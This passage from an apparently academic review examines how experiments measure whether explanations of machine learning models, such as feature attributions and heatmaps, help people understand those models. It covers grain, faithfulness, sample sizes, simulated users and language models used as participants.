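Forward simulation tests people's general grasp of the model. Counterfactual simulation tests whether they understand the effect of a change to one case, so it suits explanations of single decisions. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could find a bias. They asked participants whether a doctor had relied on a forbidden trait to diagnose an alien. Such a test has to include cases where the doctor didn't use the trait, or someone who always answers "yes" will get full marks.

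Catching errors is the least direct measure of understanding. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical punctuation heatmaps, for example, would help people catch errors without showing them how the classifier works. Asking subjects to state the rule is more direct, but researchers can only score the answers if they know the true rule, and some people can use a pattern that they can't put into words.

Forward simulation may miss partial learning. Someone can learn that a certain word makes a classifier more likely to call a review fake without knowing how the classifier weighs that word against the others in the text. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (*Explain, Edit, and Understand*, 2021) therefore asked people to edit hotel reviews to lower a classifier's confidence in the label it had given, "genuine" or "fake". One of their classifiers added up a weight for each word. People who saw the weights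 during training predicted its labels about as well as people who didn't (54.5% against 53.1%). But when they edited new reviews without seeing the weights, they lowered its confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the others.

Asking people how sure they are is also useful, because the main worry about coarse explanations is that they leave readers confidently wrong. A common penalty is the squared gap between the probability someone gives for approval and the model's actual decision, counted as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Someone who says there is a 50% chance of approval gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever the model decides, while someone who says 90% gets 0.81 if the model refuses.

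### Why ratings are not enough

Asking people how good an explanation is would be much easier than testing what they can do with it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, checked whether people's ratings predict their test results. They tested 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics on two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000.

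In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new ones. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new ones again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output on altered inputs, before and after seeing explanations of its output on the original inputs. They also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output.

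The results for the income model, with both tests combined, were as follows:

| Explanation | Average rating | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Composite of four methods | 5.10 | +0.3 |
| Anchor (if-then rules) | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Path to the opposite prediction | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Similar known case | 4.20 | +1.7 |

The composite got the second-highest rating and the smallest gain. But the margins of error on the gains were about nine or ten points, and only LIME's gain was statistically significant, so the order of the methods is not reliable. Hase and Bansal also compared ratings directly with answers in the counterfactual test. For the income model, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.6 and +5.3 points in the chance of a right answer. For film reviews, the range was −2.9 to +5.2. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that this doesn't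 prove there is no relationship, but it does mean researchers can't use ratings as a substitute for the test.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports a study in which people solved puzzles. Some got explanations they could act on, and others got "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but add no information. The two groups were about equally satisfied, but the group with actionable explanations scored significantly higher.

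### What else could explain a difference

If the explanation stays on screen during the test, it may give away the answer. LIME's display includes the model's predicted probability, for example, so people can copy the prediction without understanding anything. This could favour coarse explanations, because three group totals are easier to add up than eight contributions. To avoid this in the forward test, Hase and Bansal explained one set of cases and tested people on another. Baer and colleagues instead used heatmaps that showed where the evidence was but not which class it supported.

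Removing the explanation makes the test depend more on memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's students struggled to remember what they had learned. Arora and colleagues reduced this problem by giving people one test review after every two training reviews. But limited memory is one of the main reasons to expect coarse explanations to help, so an experiment that makes remembering easier may also remove that benefit. The experiment should require about as much memory as people will need when they use the explanation. For example, a doctor may have to remember how a model behaves from one patient to the next, whereas a loan applicant can reread a letter.

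People may also predict a model well because they know the right answer and the model is usually right. Hase and Bansal therefore chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, and someone who always gave the true answer would score only 50%. Other researchers choose tasks that people know little about. Nofshin and colleagues used alien medicine, and Arora and colleagues used fake hotel reviews because people can spot them only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 90% for the classifiers.

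If people can skip questions, readers of "mostly your credit record" might answer only the few that this explanation settles and get nearly all of them right. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every case to keep explanations that cover only a few cases from gaining an advantage.

When researchers compare existing methods, they often can't tell why one did better. LIME and Anchor, for example, differ in format, length and faithfulness, and any of these could be the reason LIME did better in a study. Nofshin and colleagues instead constructed explanations with particular properties. For example, they required an explanation to be short, then made it as faithful as that limit allowed.

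The mere presence of an explanation can affect people too. Having something to look at may make them try harder or trust the model more. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes earlier work in which placebic (uninformative) explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier. According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), most studies compare explanations with no explanation, which can't separate this effect from the effect of the information. The best experiments therefore have two control groups, one with no explanation and one with an uninformative explanation, as Colin and colleagues did. An experiment that varies grain needs an uninformative control at each grain, because a meaningless list of 50 numbers may distract people more than a meaningless list of three.

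Finally, people improve with practice. Hase and Bansal's students always made predictions first without explanations and then with them. Colin and colleagues object that some of the improvement could come from seeing the same material twice. Giving each person only one type of explanation avoids this, but it requires more participants because differences between people add noise to the comparison.

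### Crossing grain with faithfulness

A researcher can separate the effects of grain and faithfulness by testing four groups of people, one for each combination of fine or coarse and faithful or unfaithful explanations. The model should follow a rule the researcher wrote, so that its true explanation is known. The lender's sum of eight contributions would work, with the features renamed as measurements of an invented animal so that people can't rely on what they know about lending.

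The faithful explanations are easy to make. The fine one lists all eight contributions and the coarse one gives the three group totals. The unfaithful pair needs more care, because both should be wrong to the same extent. Suppose the researcher moves the −0.20 for late payments to postcode. The fine version now shows 0 for late payments and −0.26 for postcode, and the coarse version shows −0.30 for the credit record and −0.26 for postcode. Both still add up to −0.12, and both put 0.20 in the wrong place. If the researcher moved the −0.20 to debt instead, the fine version would be wrong, but the total for the credit record would still be right. (This could be a real advantage of grouping if an attribution method tends to confuse related features. But the coarse version would then be the *more* faithful one, so it couldn't test the prediction.)

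Each participant studies perhaps 20 cases with one type of explanation, with the same error in every case for the unfaithful groups. They then predict the model's output on 20 new cases without explanations. Half of the new cases differ from ones they have studied in a single feature, and half differ in a whole group of features. A fifth group gets no explanations. Suppose the four main groups got these shares of their predictions right (the numbers are invented):

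| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Coarse | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The prediction concerns the coarse, unfaithful explanation and the fine, faithful one. The difference between them has two parts:

coarse unfaithful − fine faithful = gain from coarsening − cost of unfaithfulness

The gain from coarsening is 0.72 − 0.70 = 0.02, and the loss from unfaithfulness is 0.72 − 0.67 = 0.05. The coarse, unfaithful explanation does worse than the detailed, faithful one by 0.03, so the prediction fails. An experiment with only those two groups would have shown the same net loss, but not the slight gain from coarsening.

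In the invented results, the two factors also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. Unfaithfulness reduced performance by 0.15 in the fine groups but only 0.05 in the coarse groups, so the interaction is 0.10. So coarse explanations can make errors less harmful and still not help enough to justify those errors.

### How many people it takes

For a comparison of two groups, the standard formula for the number of people in each is

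n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference in accuracy that the researcher wants to be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of accuracy among people in the same group. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ if it exists. In the four groups that Baer and colleagues tested, σ ranged from about 0.13 to 0.24, so 0.18 is a reasonable guess. To detect a difference of 0.10, each group then needs

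n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.0324 / 0.01 ≈ 51 people

An interaction takes more people because it combines the averages of four groups instead of two, which doubles the variance:

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Detecting an interaction of 0.10 requires about 102 people in each of the four groups, or 408 altogether. With that many, the experiment could also detect a difference of about 0.07 between the coarse, unfaithful group and the fine, faithful one. Detecting an interaction of 0.05 would take 407 people per group, or more than 1,600 altogether.

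A longer test can somewhat reduce the number of people needed. If people have about a 60% chance of getting each question right, luck alone gives a 20-question score a standard deviation of 0.11. Doubling the number of questions would cut σ from 0.18 to about 0.16, and comparing two groups would then take 42 people in each instead of 51. But a longer test also tires people, especially those with long explanations to study.

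Many experiments on explanations are much smaller than this. Nofshin and colleagues had about ten people in each group, which at the same σ gives 80% power to detect only differences of 0.23 or more. Hase and Bansal collected over 2,100 answers, but from only 32 people, and one person's answers tend to be similar. Hase and Bansal accounted for this in their analysis, which is partly why their margins of error are so wide.

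### Showing that coarser is no worse

Some designers would be content to show that a coarser explanation is no worse than a finer one. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because a small experiment will usually find no significant difference even when there is one. A non-inferiority test can. The researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the largest loss of accuracy that would be acceptable, and then tests whether the data rule out a loss that large:

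t = (coarse mean − fine mean + Δ) / standard error

The coarse explanation passes at the 5% level if *t* is greater than about 1.645 or, equivalently, if the lower end of a 90% confidence interval for the difference is above −Δ.

Suppose the coarse group scores 0.02 lower and the margin is 0.10. With 20 people per group, the loss could plausibly be as large as 0.11, so the coarse explanation fails the test. With 51 per group, the loss is unlikely to exceed 0.08, so the explanation passes. The ordinary test would find no significant difference at either sample size.

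If the two explanations are in fact equally good, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

This comes to about 41 people per group for a margin of 0.10 and about 161 for a margin of 0.05. If the coarse explanation is actually worse by 0.03, a margin of 0.10 requires about 82 people per group.

A sensible margin allows the coarse explanation to lose only a small part of the accuracy that readers gain from the fine one. Comparing readers of the fine explanation with the no-explanation group measures that gain. A margin of 0.10 can be too loose, even though it allows only two extra errors in 20 questions. If guessing gets half the answers right and readers of the fine explanation get 60%, someone who learned nothing would score only 0.10 lower.

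The same reasoning gives a way to refute the original prediction. If a researcher decides that a coarse, unfaithful explanation must improve accuracy by at least 0.05 to be worth having, the prediction fails when the whole confidence interval for the improvement lies below 0.05.

### Simulated users

Large experiments are expensive, and a designer may have dozens of explanations to compare. Nofshin and colleagues propose running the experiment on simulated users first and testing only the most promising explanations on people. In their system, XAIsim2real, each simulated user is a small decision tree that learns a task from ten examples. To crudely imitate human limits, the tree applies at most two tests in a row to numbers rounded to one significant figure. One version also uses only the two largest attributions to interpret an explanation, to represent someone short of time or patience.

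The simulations covered 18 combinations of task, AI model and user. They suggested that faithful explanations would be best for finding a forbidden feature. Explanations that stayed similar from case to case were best for predicting whether a change would raise or lower the output. In forward simulation, short explanations did as well as longer ones for users with no limit on attention, and better for users with a tight limit.

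Nofshin and colleagues then tested some of these results on 156 people. Of 17 differences that the simulations predicted, seven appeared when all participants were included, and 13 when only the better-performing half of each group was. None went in the opposite direction. The higher figure is weaker evidence, because selecting people by their scores makes the groups look more uniform than they are, so chance differences more easily pass as significant. With about ten people per group, failing to find a predicted difference is also weak evidence against it.

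None of the five differences predicted for people under time pressure appeared in the full group of participants, though the better-performing half did better with short explanations than with longer ones. Even that result isn't evidence for giving up faithfulness, because Nofshin and colleagues had built the model in that task so that a short explanation could still be faithful.

A decision tree that simulates a user at least makes its assumptions about people explicit. If people turn out to ignore all but the largest numbers, a researcher can add that to the simulation and run it again. XAIsim2real seems useful for deciding what to test, but a simulated user with limited attention favors short explanations partly because its designers set that limit. The simulation can't be used to measure how limited real people's attention is.

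### Language models as participants

Language models can read the same instructions as people and answer thousands of questions cheaply, but using them in place of human subjects can go wrong, as Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, with and without several types of explanation, including feature attributions. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifiers were wrong on half of the test cases.

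On several datasets, the language models scored above 0.7 when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. Always giving the true answer would score 0.5, so the language models must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. Explanations added little to these scores. In one test, a classifier sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation method linked the dentist class to words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another gave words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. One of the language models scored 0.712 on average with either method's explanations.

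Poché and colleagues think the language models mostly solved the classification task themselves instead of working out what the classifier would do. Explicitly telling the models to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the task was harder to solve directly.

One fix is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that a language model has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations, but explanations can then score well just by giving away the meaning. Poché and colleagues added a fake explanation that only named the class, for instance by linking "Class 0" to "surgeon", and it beat every real method of the same type. Their experiments used language models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. Larger models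 may make better use of explanations, but they would also know more about the tasks, which could make the problem worse.

Newer models have had some success at reproducing the results of experiments with people. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave adapted versions of five such experiments to 14 models that can process both text and images. The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 means that the models and the people ranked the conditions in the same order. However, three of the five experiments compared only three conditions, so a positive correlation in those could easily arise by chance. Three conditions have six possible orders, and half of those correlate positively with any given order.

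Kenny and colleagues also work out when a model will rank two explanations in the same order as people do. It is certain to do so if

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

where μ₁ and μ₂ are people's average scores with the two explanations, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the amounts by which the model's scores differ from them. A model that overestimates people equally with both explanations still gets the order right.

A language model used in place of human subjects will probably overestimate their scores more with fine explanations than with coarse ones, because it can read a list of 200 attributions without getting tired or losing its place. Suppose people score 0.60 with a fine explanation and 0.70 with a coarse one. If the language model overestimates these scores by 0.20 and 0.05, it will score 0.80 and 0.75, and the fine explanation will wrongly appear easier to understand.

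Interactions are even harder for language models to reproduce. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) tested language models on a task about the accuracy of news headlines and concludes that they can detect an effect and get its direction right, but may misjudge its size and how far that size differs from one group to another. An interaction is a difference between the sizes of two effects, so a language model could get both directions right and still get the interaction wrong. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that models' answers also diverge from people's when a small change in wording greatly alters the meaning. They recommend checking language models against human answers in every new application, which for the trade-off would mean running the human experiment anyway.

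Language models can still help check the materials for that experiment. If a language model can predict the classifier's outputs well without an explanation, people with similar background knowledge may be able to as well. The researcher then needs a less familiar task or more cases in which the classifier is wrong.

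## Do more faithful explanations help people understand more?

Most experiments on this question compare existing explanation methods, which differ in many ways besides faithfulness. Baer and colleagues instead took a correct explanation and made it wrong by set amounts. They also review three earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately gave people wrong explanations in tasks about birds, architectural styles and logic puzzles. People did worse with the wrong explanations. But the explanations in these experiments were either right or clearly wrong, and the researchers measured how well people did the task with an AI's help, not how well they understood the AI.

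### Making an explanation wrong by a known amount

In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 200 participants saw wavy lines, each 200 points long, and predicted whether an AI would put each line in Class A or Class B. Each line combined random ups and downs with one real feature 30 points long, which was a peak for Class A and a valley for Class B. The random peaks and valleys were about the same size as the real feature, so people couldn't pick it out from the line alone, and a heatmap marked where it was.

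In one group, the heatmap covered the feature exactly. In the other three, Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature, without changing its width, colours or smoothness. The AI was simulated, and its answers always matched the feature. Everyone made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and could see the heatmap throughout. The table shows the results for the second 20, where random guessing would score 0.50.

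| Overlap with the feature | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who stated the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

People did significantly worse with the 70% and 55% heatmaps than with the correct (100%) one, so faithfulness mattered. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 0.066, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. If the estimate is right, sliding the heatmap by four or five points out of 200 removed about a third of people's advantage over guessing. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 160 people per group.

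Between 70% and 55%, people's accuracy hardly changed, and a non-inferiority test ruled out a loss of 0.10 or more. Baer and colleagues infer a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. But accuracy at 70% was already within 0.05 of guessing, so a further loss of 0.10 would have meant doing worse than guessing. A steady decline that stops at the level of guessing would produce much the same four averages, so the flat stretch doesn't show that larger errors are harmless.

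The averages also don't show that some people worked the task out and others didn't. With the correct heatmap, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, which would happen less than 1% of the time by guessing. If the other 28 were all guessing, those 23 must have averaged about 92%. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Scores in those two groups were barely more spread out than guessing alone would produce (a standard deviation of 0.11), so hardly anyone can have learned much. Errors in the heatmap seem to have reduced the number of people who worked the task out, rather than making everybody slightly worse.

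It is less clear why a shift of nine points did so much damage. A heatmap with 70% overlap still covers most of the peak, and someone who already knew to look for a peak or a valley could probably find it. The shifted heatmaps may instead have made the rule hard to discover. During the training trials, only the group with correct heatmaps rose above guessing, by the seventh trial. But the shifted heatmaps were equally wrong in both halves of the experiment, so the results can't separate learning the rule from applying it. There was also no group without a heatmap, so it is unclear whether the shifted heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

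### Predicting the AI without being able to say how

After the test, Baer and colleagues asked people to describe the pattern the AI used. Of the 23 high scorers with correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else (such as the overall trend), and two reported no pattern. So about half of these people could predict the AI well but couldn't say what it was doing. Some may have learned to associate a shape with a class without thinking of it as a peak, and others may have found it hard to put an abstract pattern into words.

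Other people, mostly in the 85% group, named the right feature but predicted poorly. In that group, 17 people named it, slightly more than with the correct heatmap, but nine of them got fewer than 16 predictions right. Knowing the rule doesn't help much if the heatmap highlights an area slightly to one side of where the rule applies. Some of the 17 may also have been lucky, since a passing mention of "peaks" could count as correct. Another 23 people across all four groups described only the heatmap, not the line underneath. They may not have realised that the colours showed them where to look on the line.

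People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy, so it gives them little warning of a bad explanation. With the correct heatmap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although that group's accuracy was indistinguishable from guessing. Ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group with correct heatmaps, and only modestly (0.28 to 0.43).

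### Six kinds of heatmap on three tasks

Colin and colleagues tested explanations of real image classifiers on 1,150 people, with about 30 per group after they excluded careless participants. Each person studied 15 images in three sessions of five, along with the classifier's prediction for each. After every session, they predicted the classifier's output on seven new images without explanations, though they could look back at the five they had just studied.

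The score for an explanation is called its Utility. After *K* examples,

Utility-K = P(ψᴷ(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁰(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the classifier's output on a new image *x*, ψᴷ(x) is the prediction of someone who studied *K* examples with explanations, and ψ⁰(x) is the prediction of someone who studied the same examples without them. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall Utility combines the scores from the three sessions and is close to their average. For example, in the first task, people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 78%, 86% and 84% of the time in the three sessions, compared with 56%, 66% and 63% for people without explanations, which gives a Utility of 1.34.

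The three tasks were:

- **Husky or wolf.** The classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, and not on the animal.
- **Leaves.** The classifier told apart two plant families that most people have never heard of, apparently from the veins or the edges of the leaves.
- **Foxes.** A standard classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos, often confused red foxes with kit foxes.

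In the two animal tasks, the classifier was wrong on half of the images, so knowing the right animal didn't help. One control group saw no explanation, and another saw a map of the visually striking parts of the image, which has nothing to do with the classifier.

| What people saw | Grain | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the classifier | – | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
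| Grad-CAM | Coarse | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | Coarse | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | Pixels | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixels | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Saliency | Pixels | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | Pixels | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Scores in bold are significantly better than those with no explanation. Grad-CAM is coarse because it works on a small grid deep inside the network and stretches the result over the picture. Occlusion slides a patch one-tenth the size of the picture across it and records how the output changes. The other four methods use gradients to score each pixel individually. The simplest, "Saliency", uses only the size of the gradient.

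Colin and colleagues suggest that each method suits features of a certain size. The gradient varies sharply from pixel to pixel, so a Saliency map breaks a large area, such as a snowy background, into scattered specks, and people can't easily tell that the whole area matters. SmoothGrad averages out some of this noise and did better. The veins of a leaf are thin lines, which a pixel-level map can trace but a coarse map blurs.

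These results include a case in which a coarse map taught people far more than a fine one, but no clear case of the reverse. On huskies and wolves, people shown Grad-CAM's coarse maps averaged 82%, while people shown Saliency's pixel-level maps averaged 66%. On leaves, Saliency averaged 85% and Grad-CAM 83%, but a two-point gap means very little with about 30 people in each group. The best pixel-level maps reached statistical significance on leaves and the coarse maps did not, but that does not mean the difference between them was significant.

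### Where to look and what to see

None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues considered three reasons.

One possibility was that the maps were less faithful in this task, but the deletion test gave no sign of that. In the other two tasks, the least useful methods were among those with the best deletion scores, and Colin and colleagues describe the overall relationship as weak and possibly negative. An insertion test and the correlation test devised by Bhatt and colleagues did not predict Utility any better.

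Another possible explanation was that the maps might be too complicated. Colin and colleagues measured complexity by how much the map's image file could be compressed, since a simple picture compresses to a smaller file than a speckled one. Simpler maps were clearly more useful on huskies and wolves, but there was no clear pattern on leaves. The fox maps weren't noticeably more complex than the others, so complexity doesn't explain why they failed.

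Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to see there. If a map highlights a fox's ear, the reader still doesn't know whether the classifier is responding to the ear's length, shape or colour. This matters little when the highlighted areas of the two classes look obviously different, as snow and grass do, but when they look alike, the reader can't tell what distinguishes them, however faithful the map is. Colin and colleagues measured this similarity with software that approximates human judgements, and found that the methods were less useful where the areas were more alike.

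This fits the foxes, for which all six methods had similarity scores of 0.378 or more. It fits the leaves less well, because Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 there, higher than any method on the foxes, and still helped people significantly. The foxes were also only one pair of animals, so something else about them could explain the result.

The experiment with wavy lines also supports this idea. A perfectly placed heatmap showed people which stretch of the line mattered, but they had to work out for themselves that a peak meant one class and a valley the other, and more than half apparently never did. The lender's bar chart also gives each factor a name and a direction, as in "late payments −0.20". The kind of information image heatmaps carry may therefore be a bigger problem than their low faithfulness. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes a test in which 50 people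 used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier. They were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Do automatic scores predict how people do?

Researchers usually judge explanation methods by automatic tests, which makes sense only if the methods that score well are also the ones that help people.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three methods with 166 graduates in computing and communication technology. The methods were Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps look like line drawings of the object's edges. Participants saw three pictures from one class, such as a kind of object, each with an explanation, and estimated how often the classifier gets that class right. They then predicted which of six more pictures it would classify correctly.

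| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |

People did best with Grad-CAM, but its advantage was small, and on single pictures its lead over Guided Backpropagation was not significant. Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven automatic scores, including two of the three for faithfulness. Kares and colleagues conclude that automatic scores can't replace experiments with people. However, Grad-CAM did best on insertion, one of the automatic scores, so part of the disagreement is among the automatic scores.

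Kares and colleagues also looked within each method for a link between a map's scores and people's errors. Better deletion scores went with smaller errors for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores went with larger errors for LIME, and better monotonicity scores went with larger errors for Guided Backpropagation. The evidence for these links is weaker than the significance tests suggest. Everyone saw the same 12 classes, so each method had only 12 sets of maps to compare, and the analysis allowed for differences between people but not for some classes being harder to judge than others. A link could therefore appear just because the classifier happened to do unusually badly on a class with high insertion scores.

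The study also can't show whether simpler maps helped, because its two measures of complexity ranked the three methods in opposite orders.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 people without special training to decide whether a classifier's label for a picture was right. They scored heatmaps by how much they overlapped with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. For Grad-CAM on everyday pictures, the correlation between a heatmap's overlap score and participants' accuracy was very weak, between 0.15 and 0.22. For Grad-CAM on pictures of dog breeds, and for a second heatmap method on both sets of pictures, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

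These results provide little evidence about faithfulness, partly because overlap scores reflect where a person expects the evidence to be. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated the correlations only on pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, so accepting the label was always the right answer. The correlations therefore show whether a well-placed heatmap made people readier to accept a correct label, but not whether it helped them spot a wrong one.

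A weakness of all these comparisons is that heatmaps from different methods look different. Kares and colleagues, for example, showed the Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photo, the LIME maps over a faint one and the Guided Backpropagation maps with no photo underneath. The original photo appeared separately above each map, but people who saw Grad-CAM maps still had less work to do in matching the map to the photo.

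*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by showing eight versions of the Shapley value in the same bar chart with the same kind of written reasons. The versions differ mainly in what they substitute for a missing feature. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in all. Scores for faithfulness and for how few features dominate the explanation did not predict how clear people found the explanation or how much it helped them. No version made people's decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation, but explanations consistently made people more confident.

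Differences in appearance therefore can't be the whole reason automatic scores fail to predict human results. But Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured whether people judged the cases correctly, and someone can understand a fraud model better without catching more fraud. An analyst who sees the model's risk score may already have most of the useful information the model can provide.

### Do attributions help at all?

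Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, come close to the view that feature attributions teach people almost nothing. If that is right, making attributions more faithful can't be expected to help much. The researchers showed 796 people bar charts of what drove two models' predictions of Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Both were tested on New York listings, so the New York model was always more accurate. A control group saw bars of random lengths.

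| Source of the bars | Basic features | With extra categories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Ridge and lasso are simple models that add up weighted features. Each model is its own explanation, so the explanation could not misrepresent the model. Overall, people did no better with these explanations than with random bars. They did best with SHAP, but only on the data with extra categories, where they also did well with random bars. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with random bars chose the model with the smaller error on the example they were shown. That choice would have been right in six out of ten cases on that data and five out of ten on the other data.

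The number of features in the chart, from one to 19, had no detectable effect on people's accuracy. This result supports neither the view that extra information helps nor the view that extra reading hurts. But to pick the better model, people had to judge which features should matter for prices in New York, and even a perfectly faithful chart of a model's weights doesn't show that. Dinu and colleagues say they measured only whether a novice can use ranked features to tell which of two models is more accurate.

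Nguyen and colleagues found a similar result with images. One of their groups saw heatmaps from a program that marks the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. This group judged 72.1% of labels for everyday pictures correctly, compared with 72.6% for people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and 72.4% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. Showing people three similar pictures from the training data worked better than any heatmap (76.1%). These figures come from a deliberately hard mixture, in which two-thirds of the labels were wrong. When they reweighted the results to match ordinary pictures, all the heatmaps helped, including those made without the classifier. The benefit must then have come largely from drawing people's eyes to the object, which a heatmap can do without being faithful to the classifier.

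Heatmaps didn't help people identify dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart, and one of the two attribution methods made them significantly less accurate (56.7%, against 61.7% when they saw only the classifier's confidence). This doesn't fit the idea that explanations matter most when people know least. Someone who doesn't know what distinguishes the breeds can't use a heatmap over a dog's body, but may still take it as evidence that the classifier has found something.

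*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of heatmap experiments, is more favourable. It reports that people with heatmaps tended to do better than guessing, with exceptions for some objects, methods and kinds of prediction. But people can often do better than guessing without a heatmap, so this is weak evidence that heatmaps help. The husky and wolf task remains the best evidence that attributions can help people learn something real about a model. People with Grad-CAM did about 20 points better on it than people without explanations, and a map unrelated to the classifier gave no benefit.

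### Fitting the results together

Faithfulness made a large difference in the experiment with wavy lines, which is compatible with faithfulness scores hardly predicting anything in the comparisons of existing methods.

A Saliency map and a Grad-CAM map of the same picture differ in grain and noise as well as in faithfulness. If the more faithful maps are also noisier, the noise may offset what readers gain from the faithfulness, and faithfulness will seem to make no difference. The methods may also be too similar in faithfulness for a difference to show, whereas Baer and colleagues included heatmaps that were almost half wrong. People who look at photos can also often fall back on what they know about the world, while people who looked at the wavy lines had only the heatmap.

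The faithfulness scores are another weakness in the evidence, because a deletion score may be biased against coarse maps. Grad-CAM gives nearly the same value to neighbouring pixels, so its map doesn't show which pixel in a patch of snow to delete first, and this may lower its score. But if the classifier relies on the snow as a whole, a map that marks all of it describes the classifier well. Grad-CAM's success with the huskies is therefore uncertain support for giving up faithfulness, because its maps may not have been less faithful in any way that mattered.

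Together, the results strongly suggest that faithfulness matters to understanding, but they also give good reason to doubt that a slightly better deletion score helps a reader at all. A designer choosing between two methods with similar scores would do better to ask whether the explanation's units match the size of what the model relies on, and whether the reader can see what the model responds to as well as where in the input it is.

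These studies don't show how much faithfulness is worth giving up for a simpler explanation. The comparisons of methods changed both grain and faithfulness, and the controlled experiment changed only faithfulness, so neither varied the two separately. This matters because a coarse heatmap errs differently from a shifted one. Suppose a heatmap marks a stretch 60 points long with the 30-point peak in the middle. Only half of the stretch covers the peak, so on the scale that Baer and colleagues used, the heatmap would count as worse than any they tested. But a reader might well learn the rule from it, because it contains the whole peak, in the same position every time, while a shifted heatmap cuts off one side of the peak or the other at random.

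## Does less detail help people understand more?

Whether people learn more from a shorter explanation depends mainly on what it leaves out and what they have to do with the rest. Leaving out features that make no difference seems to help, but it usually seems to hurt when the explanation omits a whole stage of the model or whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. The reader's expertise probably matters too, but the main experiments on detail did not compare experts with novices.

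### Four ways to explain a music recommender

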